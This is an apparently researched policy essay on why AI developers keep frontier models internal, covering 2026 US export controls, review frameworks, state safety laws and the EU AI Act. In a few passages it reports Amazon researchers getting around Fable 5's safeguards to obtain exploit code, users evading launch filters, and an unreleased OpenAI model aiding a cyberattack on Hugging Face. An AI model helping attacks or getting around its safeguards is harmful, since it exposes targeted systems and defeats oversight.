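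A developer that withholds a model only to keep it from rivals has no reason to restrict its own researchers. But OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also deactivated another unreleased model after it played a key part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune (2026). Deactivating a model is strong evidence of a safety motive, unless the company already has a better model. Anthropic's heavy internal use of Mythos Preview is not much evidence against its stated motive, because a company worried about criminals can still trust its own staff.

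A developer that is sincerely worried about hacking should want defenders to have the model. Anthropic gave it to Google, a direct rival, which is hard to explain if the main aim was to keep it from competitors. But Google had invested in Anthropic, and the access was only for security work. Many of the partners were also large companies that could pay high prices, so this evidence doesn't rule out Thompson's explanation.

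A developer trying to extend its lead would be expected to keep training at full speed. OpenAI paused new training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, while Anthropic maintained in August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called OpenAI's effort legitimate but thought that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. A pause can therefore serve a company's interests too. Slowing one model also sacrifices less than it seems to if the chips can be used for other work, as most of those freed by the restrictions on Astra were.

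OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing the model two days later. The danger remained, so the company relied on new safeguards and limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

Anthropic's timing is more awkward. In late May it reported "swift progress" on safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards a general release would need and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5, shortly after filing confidentially to sell shares.

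Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. A possible innocent explanation is that it settled for strong ones that also blocked many harmless requests. The company did describe its launch settings as deliberately conservative. But users apparently found ways around them soon afterwards, shortly before the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access.

The quick release is good evidence against the theory that Anthropic was using safety as an excuse to keep Mythos-class models to itself. Anthropic expected to have at least six months before many rivals caught up, yet it started selling them within days of making that forecast. If commercial interests distorted its judgement, they more likely made it release too early. Employees at both companies told Mills they feared this.

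It is too soon to apply most of these tests to the models that employees were debating in November. If the companies offer customers only narrow products while their own researchers use the full models freely, unreliable behaviour would be a poor explanation for the restriction. Fear of misuse could still explain it, but then the companies should also be giving outside defenders access.

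## Government pressure to restrict frontier releases

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their launch, then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers. Neither company had wanted to withhold its models. But while customers waited, the companies' American staff could still use them, as they could have if the companies had chosen to keep the models internal.

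The government took six main steps that year, and only one of them had the force of law for developers:

| Date | Step | Legal force for developers | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of April | Request not to widen access to Claude Mythos Preview | None | Anthropic widened access from 2 June |
| 2 June | Executive order on frontier models | Voluntary | Led to the August framework |
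| 12 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Licence requirement, with criminal and civil penalties | Eased on 26 June, lifted on 30 June |
| Late June | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | None | General release on 9 July |
| August | Framework for reviewing models before release | Voluntary | Still unpublished on 10 September |
| 29 September | Accord with six companies | Voluntary | First deadlines on 31 December |

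### The request about Mythos

Around the end of April the White House asked Anthropic not to give Mythos Preview to anyone beyond the roughly 50 organisations that already had it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report discussed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials seem to have worried that the model's abilities would reach the wrong people. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough compute to serve both more customers and the US government.

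The White House had no legal authority to block the expansion, so Anthropic could in theory have refused. It is unclear whether officials ever withdrew the request. Anthropic widened access on 2 June, so the limit lasted roughly a month. It probably did the company little harm, since Anthropic was short of chips and could not have served many more customers.

The concern about compute shows that the government wanted to use the model as well as control it. Customers normally have to pay more for scarce capacity, but the government asked Anthropic to turn other customers away.

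### The executive order of 2 June

Donald Trump signed an executive order on frontier models the same day. He had cancelled a signing planned for 21 May because he disliked the text, and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS. The final version cut the government's time to review a model from the 90 days originally proposed to 30, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

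The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a review that works as follows:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing will count.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
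4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Its binding instructions are for government agencies.

Under the order, the 30 days come before limited release, though news reports often described them as a wait before public release. If only the partners then have access to the model for a few months, the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

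The threshold also depends only on hacking ability. It would not cover a model that doubled the pace of AI research but was mediocre at hacking, even though developers have the most reason to keep such a model for internal use. This gap may not matter much in practice, since hacking and AI research both depend heavily on coding skill.

Other parts of the order encourage wider access. The government promises to help the best and most secure technology reach users quickly, and the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A developer that kept such a model entirely to itself would work against this policy.

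### Ninety minutes' notice

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House.

At 1:15 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic asked for details, because the Commerce Department's own tests of Fable 5 had not revealed significant concerns. At 5:21 p.m. the company learned that the government was imposing export controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in a letter that Anthropic now needed a licence to distribute the models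 "to all destinations worldwide" or to share them with anyone who was not a US citizen.

US export law can treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. The letter therefore affected Anthropic's customers in the United States as well as abroad. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, though its other models stayed on sale. An earlier Biden administration measure had restricted only the export of certain models' weights.

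The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, as the company pointed out in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). These include some of its founders, according to the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026). So although officials justified the order by the danger of customers misusing the model, it also restricted the model's use inside the company.

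Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington and negotiated for more than two weeks. On 26 June the government let it restore access to Mythos 5 for a named list of about 100 US companies and agencies, including their foreign staff. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

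In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to important models and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. It trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

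### The request about GPT-5.6

Before Anthropic's dispute was over, the government also put pressure on OpenAI. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

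Sam Altman told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, but OpenAI complied. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later, and it came on 9 July. OpenAI's experience may have influenced Google. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google said on 21 July that it had let the government see its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

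The request delayed GPT-5.6 by about two weeks. In the earlier example, where a new model earns $400 million a week more than the old one, a delay that long would cost $800 million. OpenAI's actual loss was probably smaller, since the approved partners could already use the model.

### A secret framework and a public accord

Officials finished the review framework by the order's deadline of 1 August and presented it to developers at the White House three days later. The companies that attended agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration did not plan to publish it. The public does not know which models it covers, what thresholds it sets or who the trusted partners will be. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

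Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Smaller developers object on more practical grounds. As Semafor pointed out, a company that officials haven't briefed has to decide whether to join a process it can't read about. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

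If reviews delay newcomers more than the leaders, the leaders will face less competition. They could then withhold their best models without losing as much business, because customers would have fewer alternatives.

The accord of 29 September is public but voluntary. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

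The accord had no dates until December. By the end of the year, each company is now supposed to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

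In early December 2026, none of these steps required a US developer to get permission before releasing a model. That could change. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering giving the accord legal force. The government could also use export controls again, with as little warning as in June.

### Why companies agree to voluntary requests

A developer can refuse a voluntary request, but officials can make refusal expensive. A developer that cares only about money should comply if

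*c* < *q* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of complying, *q* is how much refusal raises the chance of punishment and *L* is what the punishment would cost. In the earlier example, a two-week delay costs $800 million and a twelve-week suspension costs $4.8 billion. The developer should therefore agree to the delay if refusing raises the chance of such a suspension by more than one in six.

The government showed on 12 June that it was willing to suspend a model, which must have raised other developers' estimates of *q*. OpenAI received its request within two weeks. But fear of export controls can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, because the company had begun working with officials on the release before Anthropic's models went offline.

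#### Export controls

Export controls were the government's most powerful way to pressure AI developers. Anthropic took its models down within hours of the export control order. The threat of such controls also puts pressure on a company with no customers, because a ban on access by foreign nationals can shut out part of its research staff.

The government's leverage may weaken as developers learn to check users' nationality. Lutnick's letter did not forbid sales to American citizens, so a developer with good identity checks could have kept selling to them. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need such controls (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). But checking every user's nationality would put off customers, and a global business would still lose most of its market.

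#### Government contracts

The government had tried to use contracts against Anthropic earlier in the year. When the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, the Pentagon responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, signed agreements with the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

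Anthropic still did not give in. Some officials kept pursuing a classified contract between the company and the NSA because they thought its technology was too important to lose. Cutting off a developer with one of the best models also hurts the agencies that want to use that model, so contracts give the government less leverage than they appear to.

#### The relationship

Officials can also cause trouble for a developer in ways that no single law or contract covers. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had just filed to sell shares, and that open hostility with the administration could have disrupted the sale. The fear that officials might turn off Anthropic's models whenever they liked could have disrupted it too. OpenAI was also preparing a share sale. A company that soon needs outside money has more reason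 to avoid a public fight than one that can wait.

### The argument about licensing

Officials had a serious reason to act. Democrats, Republicans and researchers all agreed that the latest models could carry out cyberattacks, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter told PBS NewsHour's Sy and Hudgins. David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the flaw in Fable 5 and Dario Amodei had refused to fix it. He thought Anthropic had put keeping its product on sale ahead of safety. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations disputed this, saying Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns.

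Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, according to anonymous sources cited in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). If the group did have access, that would be a much better reason for the order than Amazon's discovery.

Amazon's discovery was weak evidence of a new danger. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same attack demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but several people in government also thought Amazon's document was misleading, because OpenAI's best model, which stayed on sale, had the same abilities.

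Limits on release also don't address every hacking risk. They would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, in which an unreleased OpenAI model played a key part.

Dean Ball called the April request "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". After the events of June, he wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation that the supposedly voluntary executive order had created an involuntary licensing regime. He mainly complained that nobody knew how to qualify for a licence. He thought even the administration could not say what precautions would make it comfortable with a general release.

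Ball's description was right for June, when Anthropic needed a licence and OpenAI waited for approval as if it needed one too. It fits less well after that, because developers released several strong models from July to November, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI itself considered a serious cyber risk. Either the reviews became quicker or the government became less strict, and outsiders can't tell which while the framework is secret.

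Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, agreed with Ball that the process was bad but was more sympathetic to its purpose. He thought private companies should not decide alone who gets capabilities that matter to national security. He objected to a government improvising without a law or clear thresholds. Anthropic took a similar position after its models returned, and called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. It is consistent to ask for rules and object to a 90-minute ultimatum, although Evans found it funny that people who had spent years asking for restrictions disliked the ones they got.

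Customers complained mostly about losing a useful tool. More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to Lutnick that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, as saying that the order shortened the already brief time defenders had to prepare before attackers learned to use such models. A ban on foreigners could also split up security teams. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, opposed the restriction but expected that a later model might warrant one.

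### What a limit on release does for the developer

A government that delays a release but leaves internal use alone gives the developer's researchers a longer period of exclusive use. How much this adds to the capability gap depends on the pace of research. If research goes *M* times as fast with the model as without AI, a wait of *d* days adds *d* × *M* days of unaided progress:

| Research multiplier | Added by a 30-day wait | Added by a 90-day wait |
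|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 39 days | 117 days |
| 2 | 60 days | 180 days |
| 5 | 150 days | 450 days |

A rule that seems mild today could therefore create a very large gap once AI greatly speeds up research. Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 would then matter a lot.

A government review delays a release only if the developer would otherwise have released sooner. METR observed an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 about 47 days before its launch. A 30-day review could have run during those weeks without delaying the launch, while a 90-day review might have delayed it by up to six weeks. The current review window may therefore have almost no effect on a developer that plans ahead.

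#### Freed compute

A release limit can also free chips for research. If the government forbids a developer from selling access to a model, the developer can move the chips it had set aside for customers to research without losing any sales.

In a short interruption, using the freed chips for research would offset little of the loss. Suppose the imaginary developer with $60 billion in revenue loses the customers who use 10% of its total compute for 18 days, the length of the controls on Fable 5. Research would run about 9.5% faster and gain less than two days of progress, while the company would lose about $590 million in sales. In reality, many customers would switch to an older model, as Fable 5 customers could switch to Opus 4.8, so the company would lose less revenue but also free fewer chips.

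#### Someone else to blame

Customers and investors may resent a developer for withholding its best model, but they have little reason to blame it when the law requires it to. The executives sent their June letter to the government, calling for Anthropic to get its models back. A few days earlier, users had been angry at Anthropic itself when Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research came to light.

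Government pressure could be useful to a company that already wanted to delay a release. The company could accept an informal request with little protest, or even encourage one, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had wanted the delay. They can therefore infer little about what a developer would have done otherwise from the fact that it withheld a model at the government's request.

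In June, Anthropic and OpenAI didn't seem to want an excuse to keep their models for internal use. Anthropic talked to officials every day to get its models back, and Altman objected in writing to the restriction on GPT-5.6. The restrictions gave both companies an unusually good opportunity to keep the models to themselves, so their opposition is some of the best evidence that, in mid-2026, they valued sales more than exclusive use.

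#### Rivals under the same rule

A limit that covers every leading developer makes waiting cheaper for all of them, because none can take the others' sales by releasing first.

In June the government restricted only Anthropic for nearly two weeks, while OpenAI could still sell a model with the same abilities that worried officials. A one-sided limit makes a developer lose customers as well as time, which gives it a strong reason to return to market quickly. An American rule applied evenly would still not cover Chinese developers, who Evans thought were at most a year behind.

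### What it costs the developer

The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 came at the start of the period when a new model earns the most. If the model would have earned $400 million a week more than its predecessor, the suspension cost about $1 billion. It may have cost more than delaying the launch by 18 days, because customers had already begun to build on the model. Evans asked how anyone could build a company around a model that "could be turned off tomorrow". He expected some customers to respond by using several models or running open ones on their own machines.

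The uncertainty will affect later releases too, though probably not enough to stop them. Suppose a developer expects $26 billion from a new model over six months and sees a 10% chance that the government will suspend it for twelve weeks. If its older model keeps selling, the expected loss is $480 million, less than 2% of the total. The developer therefore has good reason to start with a limited release, brief officials early and set the safety filters high, but not to keep the model internal. Anthropic promised to take roughly those precautions.

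If an experimental model like Anthropic's Model 2 would earn only a few hundred million dollars, its developer might decide not to sell it because of even a modest chance of a fight with the government.

Companies may also become less open with officials. A lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would cooperate with government testing if it thought the results were inaccurate and could lead to such aggressive action. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy nonprofit, expected companies to spend their time competing for political favours when they should be trying to please customers. A developer that distrusts officials might tell them less about its strongest models, and the easiest way to do that is not to release those models.

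### Government access to internal models

Developers can avoid review by keeping a model internal. The executive order counts the 30 days back from a planned release to partners, so they never begin for a model with no planned release. Anthropic's promise of early access similarly refers to testing "before broad release". A developer could therefore keep a model internal for years without either commitment clearly applying to it. No developer is known to have withheld a model for this reason, but the incentive will grow if reviews become slower or stricter.

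If a company announced that an internal model was far better than anything on sale, officials would probably soon ask for it. Agencies want to use the best models, as the dispute over Anthropic's compute showed in April. The NSA wants them for intelligence analysis and finding software flaws. Officials could use the same means to get the model that they used to restrict releases.

Officials also have reason to resist a private monopoly. Hashim's argument against unilateral decisions applies to withholding as well as release, because if letting a company decide alone who may use a powerful hacking tool is dangerous, so is letting it keep the tool for itself.

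Sharing a model only with the government would still be very different from releasing it, because rivals and most customers would get no access. The developer would earn some money and gain a powerful ally with an interest in keeping the model secret. It would also have to give up some compute and perhaps some control over how the government used the model. Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon began over how the military could use the company's models.

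### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export it would restrict, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use a model in China through a website, an app or an API.

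The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of Lutnick's order, which stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models wherever the chips were. A developer could still sell access to foreign customers from its own data centres. Such a rule protects the technology without taking away much revenue, so it gives developers less reason to keep a model internal.

China's draft export rules could affect open-weight models more than closed ones, because publishing the weights lets anyone deploy the model anywhere. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, developers must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according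 to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The exemption for public technology could briefly encourage Chinese developers to publish more, since the rules should not cover models released before they take effect. After that, even a simple licence requirement would let officials delay or refuse the release of a strong model.

American developers would benefit if that happened. With less competition from Chinese open-weight models, OpenAI and Anthropic could sell weaker models for longer, and keeping their best ones for research would cost them less.

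## Laws that apply at release and laws that cover internal use

If a legal duty begins when a model reaches customers, a developer can postpone it by using the model only internally, or avoid it by never releasing the model. Withholding a model does not postpone or avoid duties that begin with training or internal use. Three US states have laws with both kinds of duty, and it is unclear how far the European Union's AI Act covers internal models.

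| Law | Duties that begin at release | Duties that cover internal use | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Public report on the model | Risk framework, quarterly summaries for the state, incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Public report on the model | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; registration of the developer | January 2027 |
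| Illinois's SB 315 | Public report on the model | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; yearly audit | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Detailed report on the model, under a code of practice | Disputed | August 2025 for general-purpose models |

### What begins at release

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. By the time it deploys a model, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

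Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. California's definition is hard to read that way because it refers to third parties, and a company's own staff are not a third party.

However, the definition seems to cover limited release. The organisations that used Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their software, for example, were third parties doing real work. A developer that wants to avoid the public report therefore has to turn away even a short list of paying customers. Access for outside testers such as METR doesn't count, because the law excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model.

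A developer that withholds a model also avoids having to report on later versions. Developers must publish a new report whenever they release a substantially modified model, but they can retrain an internal model every day without publishing anything.

### What California requires for internal models

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. It must cover the security of unreleased models and the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, these developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

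So a large developer that withholds its best model still has to assess the model's risks, but it doesn't have to tell the public the results. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, so rivals won't see them. A company worried about competitors probably values that secrecy more than it would value being spared the report.

The law requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer reviews risks before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The most disputed word in the law is "extensively". Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that neither California nor New York defines it. It could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it or how heavily the company relies on it.

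This gap has limited effect. The duties to manage internal risks and send summaries don't depend on the word "extensively", and Anthropic's heavy use of Model 2 would surely count as extensive. The ambiguity mostly helps a company whose researchers are trying out a new model for a few weeks.

A bigger weakness is that the summaries can lack detail. Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53 does not specify what a developer must disclose about its internal models. Kwon and Casper add that officials receive summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent way to check them. Officials may also receive the summaries late, and if AI greatly speeds up research, the company may already have replaced the model that a summary describes.

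The duties on internal use also depend on revenue. A company that sells nothing may never reach $500 million, and below that it needs no framework and sends no summaries. Safe Superintelligence, which has no revenue, would be exempt from both duties even if it trained a model above the computing threshold, unless a larger company controlled it. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers. A company that withholds all its models therefore has the fewest duties under the law. OpenAI and Anthropic don't qualify for the exemption because sales of their other models keep them far above the revenue threshold.

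### What New York and Illinois add

The three state laws are nearly identical in their definitions and main requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. New York adds a registration rule. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement with the Department of Financial Services. This duty can begin with training, so a developer cannot avoid it by withholding a model from release. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but not its models.

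The RAISE Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If a developer trained a model in California and let only its staff there use it, the Act would not cover that model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, so a general release would normally bring the model under New York's rules. Withholding the model would still reduce the developer's legal duties only a little, because California's duties on internal use would still apply.

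Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

The audit requirement applies to a company based on its size, whether or not it releases anything. In the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks all the duties in the section on risk frameworks, including those on internal use, and can see unredacted versions of documents that are redacted for the public. A developer that kept a much better model for internal use would have to show an outsider how it manages the risks, though the auditor would mostly be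 checking whether the company follows its own rules.

### The dispute over the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A system is one or more models plus the software and tools that let people use them. The Act applies when a company puts a system "into service", which includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, the main text mentions only "placing on the market". On a plain reading, a developer's internal system could be covered while the model inside it is not.

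*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) argues that the Act covers most internal models. Its best evidence is Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff who use a model for research normally connect it to code, data and chips, so they are using a system. Kwon and Casper reach the same conclusion, but they rely on an earlier version of Pistillo's paper, so their agreement adds little independent support.

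An exclusion in the same recital weakens this argument, though Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote. It covers a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a model running experiments for next year's product is not essential to anything it sells today, and a regulator could answer that the model is essential to providing next year's product. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so a court might give either part of Recital 97 less weight than the main text.

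Pistillo also quotes European Commission guidelines that list use "for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. This helps his case, though he doubts that the natural meaning of "placing on the market" is that broad.

Two exemptions for research could help a developer that wants to keep its model outside the Act:

- The Act does not apply to models or systems built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A general model that also writes product code would not qualify, but a specialised AI researcher might. Pistillo thinks that research aimed at better products falls outside the exemption, because Recital 25 of the Act treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research. The Act defines neither term, so he looks to EU chemicals law for a guide to where the line falls. That law separates small laboratory experiments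 from product development, but he admits that the comparison is imperfect, since some pure science is enormous.
- The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market or a system enters service. Pistillo reads this as covering the work that comes before internal deployment, not the internal use itself. A developer could reply that staff are still testing the model while they use it.

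The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is similarly unclear about internal use. Signatories must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. When they place a model on the market, they must also give regulators a detailed report on how they have used the model to develop other models. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a purely internal model, regulators would mainly see the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. But if Pistillo is right that Recital 97 counts internal use as placing a model on the market, developers should have to submit the detailed report even for models they withhold.

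An American developer can more easily limit its exposure by keeping the model out of Europe. It could stop its European staff from using the model or its output and still sell access in the United States. So EU law gives a company more reason to withhold a model from Europeans than to withhold it from everyone.

### How much a developer could save

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives the same limits for Illinois. These fines are tiny compared with the revenue from a major release. If GPT-6 Astra added about $200 million a week to OpenAI's revenue, that added revenue reached $1 million in about 50 minutes and $3 million in about two and a half hours.

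A developer that intends to obey the law would compare the lost sales with the cost of compliance, not with the fines. If 50 employees who each cost $1 million a year spent three months preparing the report for a release, the work would cost $12.5 million, or about ten hours of Astra's added revenue. Even ten times that cost would equal less than five days of that revenue.

Withholding a model probably saves less than this. All three states accept a system card as the public report if it contains the required information, and the leading developers were publishing system cards before these laws took effect. The report would be expensive only if it delayed the launch, since each week of delay would cost $200 million. A developer can avoid the delay by writing the report while the model is still in testing.

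The EU can impose much larger fines. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of its rules on general-purpose models. For a developer with $60 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.8 billion, or nine weeks of Astra's added revenue. A company unsure whether its model complies might delay a European launch to avoid a fine. But if the rules cover internal use, the company could also be fined for wrongly assuming that its internal model was exempt.

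No developer is publicly known to have kept a model entirely internal to avoid any of these four laws, and Kwon and Casper don't name one. In one of the closest cases, Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models in the EU because it found European regulation unpredictable, but it released them elsewhere. In the other, Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 because of a direct government order, not to avoid a duty that came with release.

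A company that kept a model internal for legal reasons would have little reason to say so, so the lack of known cases is only modest evidence that this isn't happening. Stronger evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing frontier models throughout 2026, with SB 53 in force. OpenAI has also endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState. It may have done so partly to prevent stricter rules, but a company that found the duties a serious obstacle to release would be unlikely to endorse them.

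Kwon and Casper warn that the most capable systems may stay internal, where oversight is weakest. They expect companies to keep them internal mainly to protect a competitive advantage, and they are probably right about the motive, given the sums involved. At current costs, the state laws are very unlikely to make a developer withhold a model it would otherwise sell. But the laws let a developer that already wants secrecy keep its risk assessments from the public as long as it has no outside users.

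## How long models stay internal, and how large the gap is

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and gave it to paying ChatGPT users on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. The company said it had spent six months making the model safer and more reliable. Some people had been using an early version through Microsoft's Bing search engine since February, without knowing it was GPT-4.

OpenAI held back Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, for much longer. It developed the model in late 2022, used it for the ready-made voices in its products, and let a small group of partners start testing it in late 2023. In March 2025 ordinary customers still couldn't use it to copy voices, because OpenAI was worried about impersonation. Copying voices doesn't speed up AI research, so one of the longest known delays had nothing to do with a model's value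 to researchers.

### The record since 2024

OpenAI published test results for o3, one of its reasoning models, on 20 December 2024 and released the model on 16 April 2025. Before that release, customers could already buy deep research, a product that ran on a version of o3. OpenAI's next well-known internal model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the company planned to keep it internal for months.

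Dates are easier to find for 2026, mostly because Anthropic and OpenAI described some internal models before selling them. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, with subscribers and API customers due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that businesses got it early so they could fix their vulnerabilities. The organisations with access to Claude Mythos Preview had nine weeks to fix theirs before Anthropic released Fable 5.

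Each delay in the table starts from the earliest known date of internal use. Where that date is marked "by", the true delay may be longer.

| Model | First known internal use | Limited release | General release | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | February 2023, in Bing | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | OpenAI |
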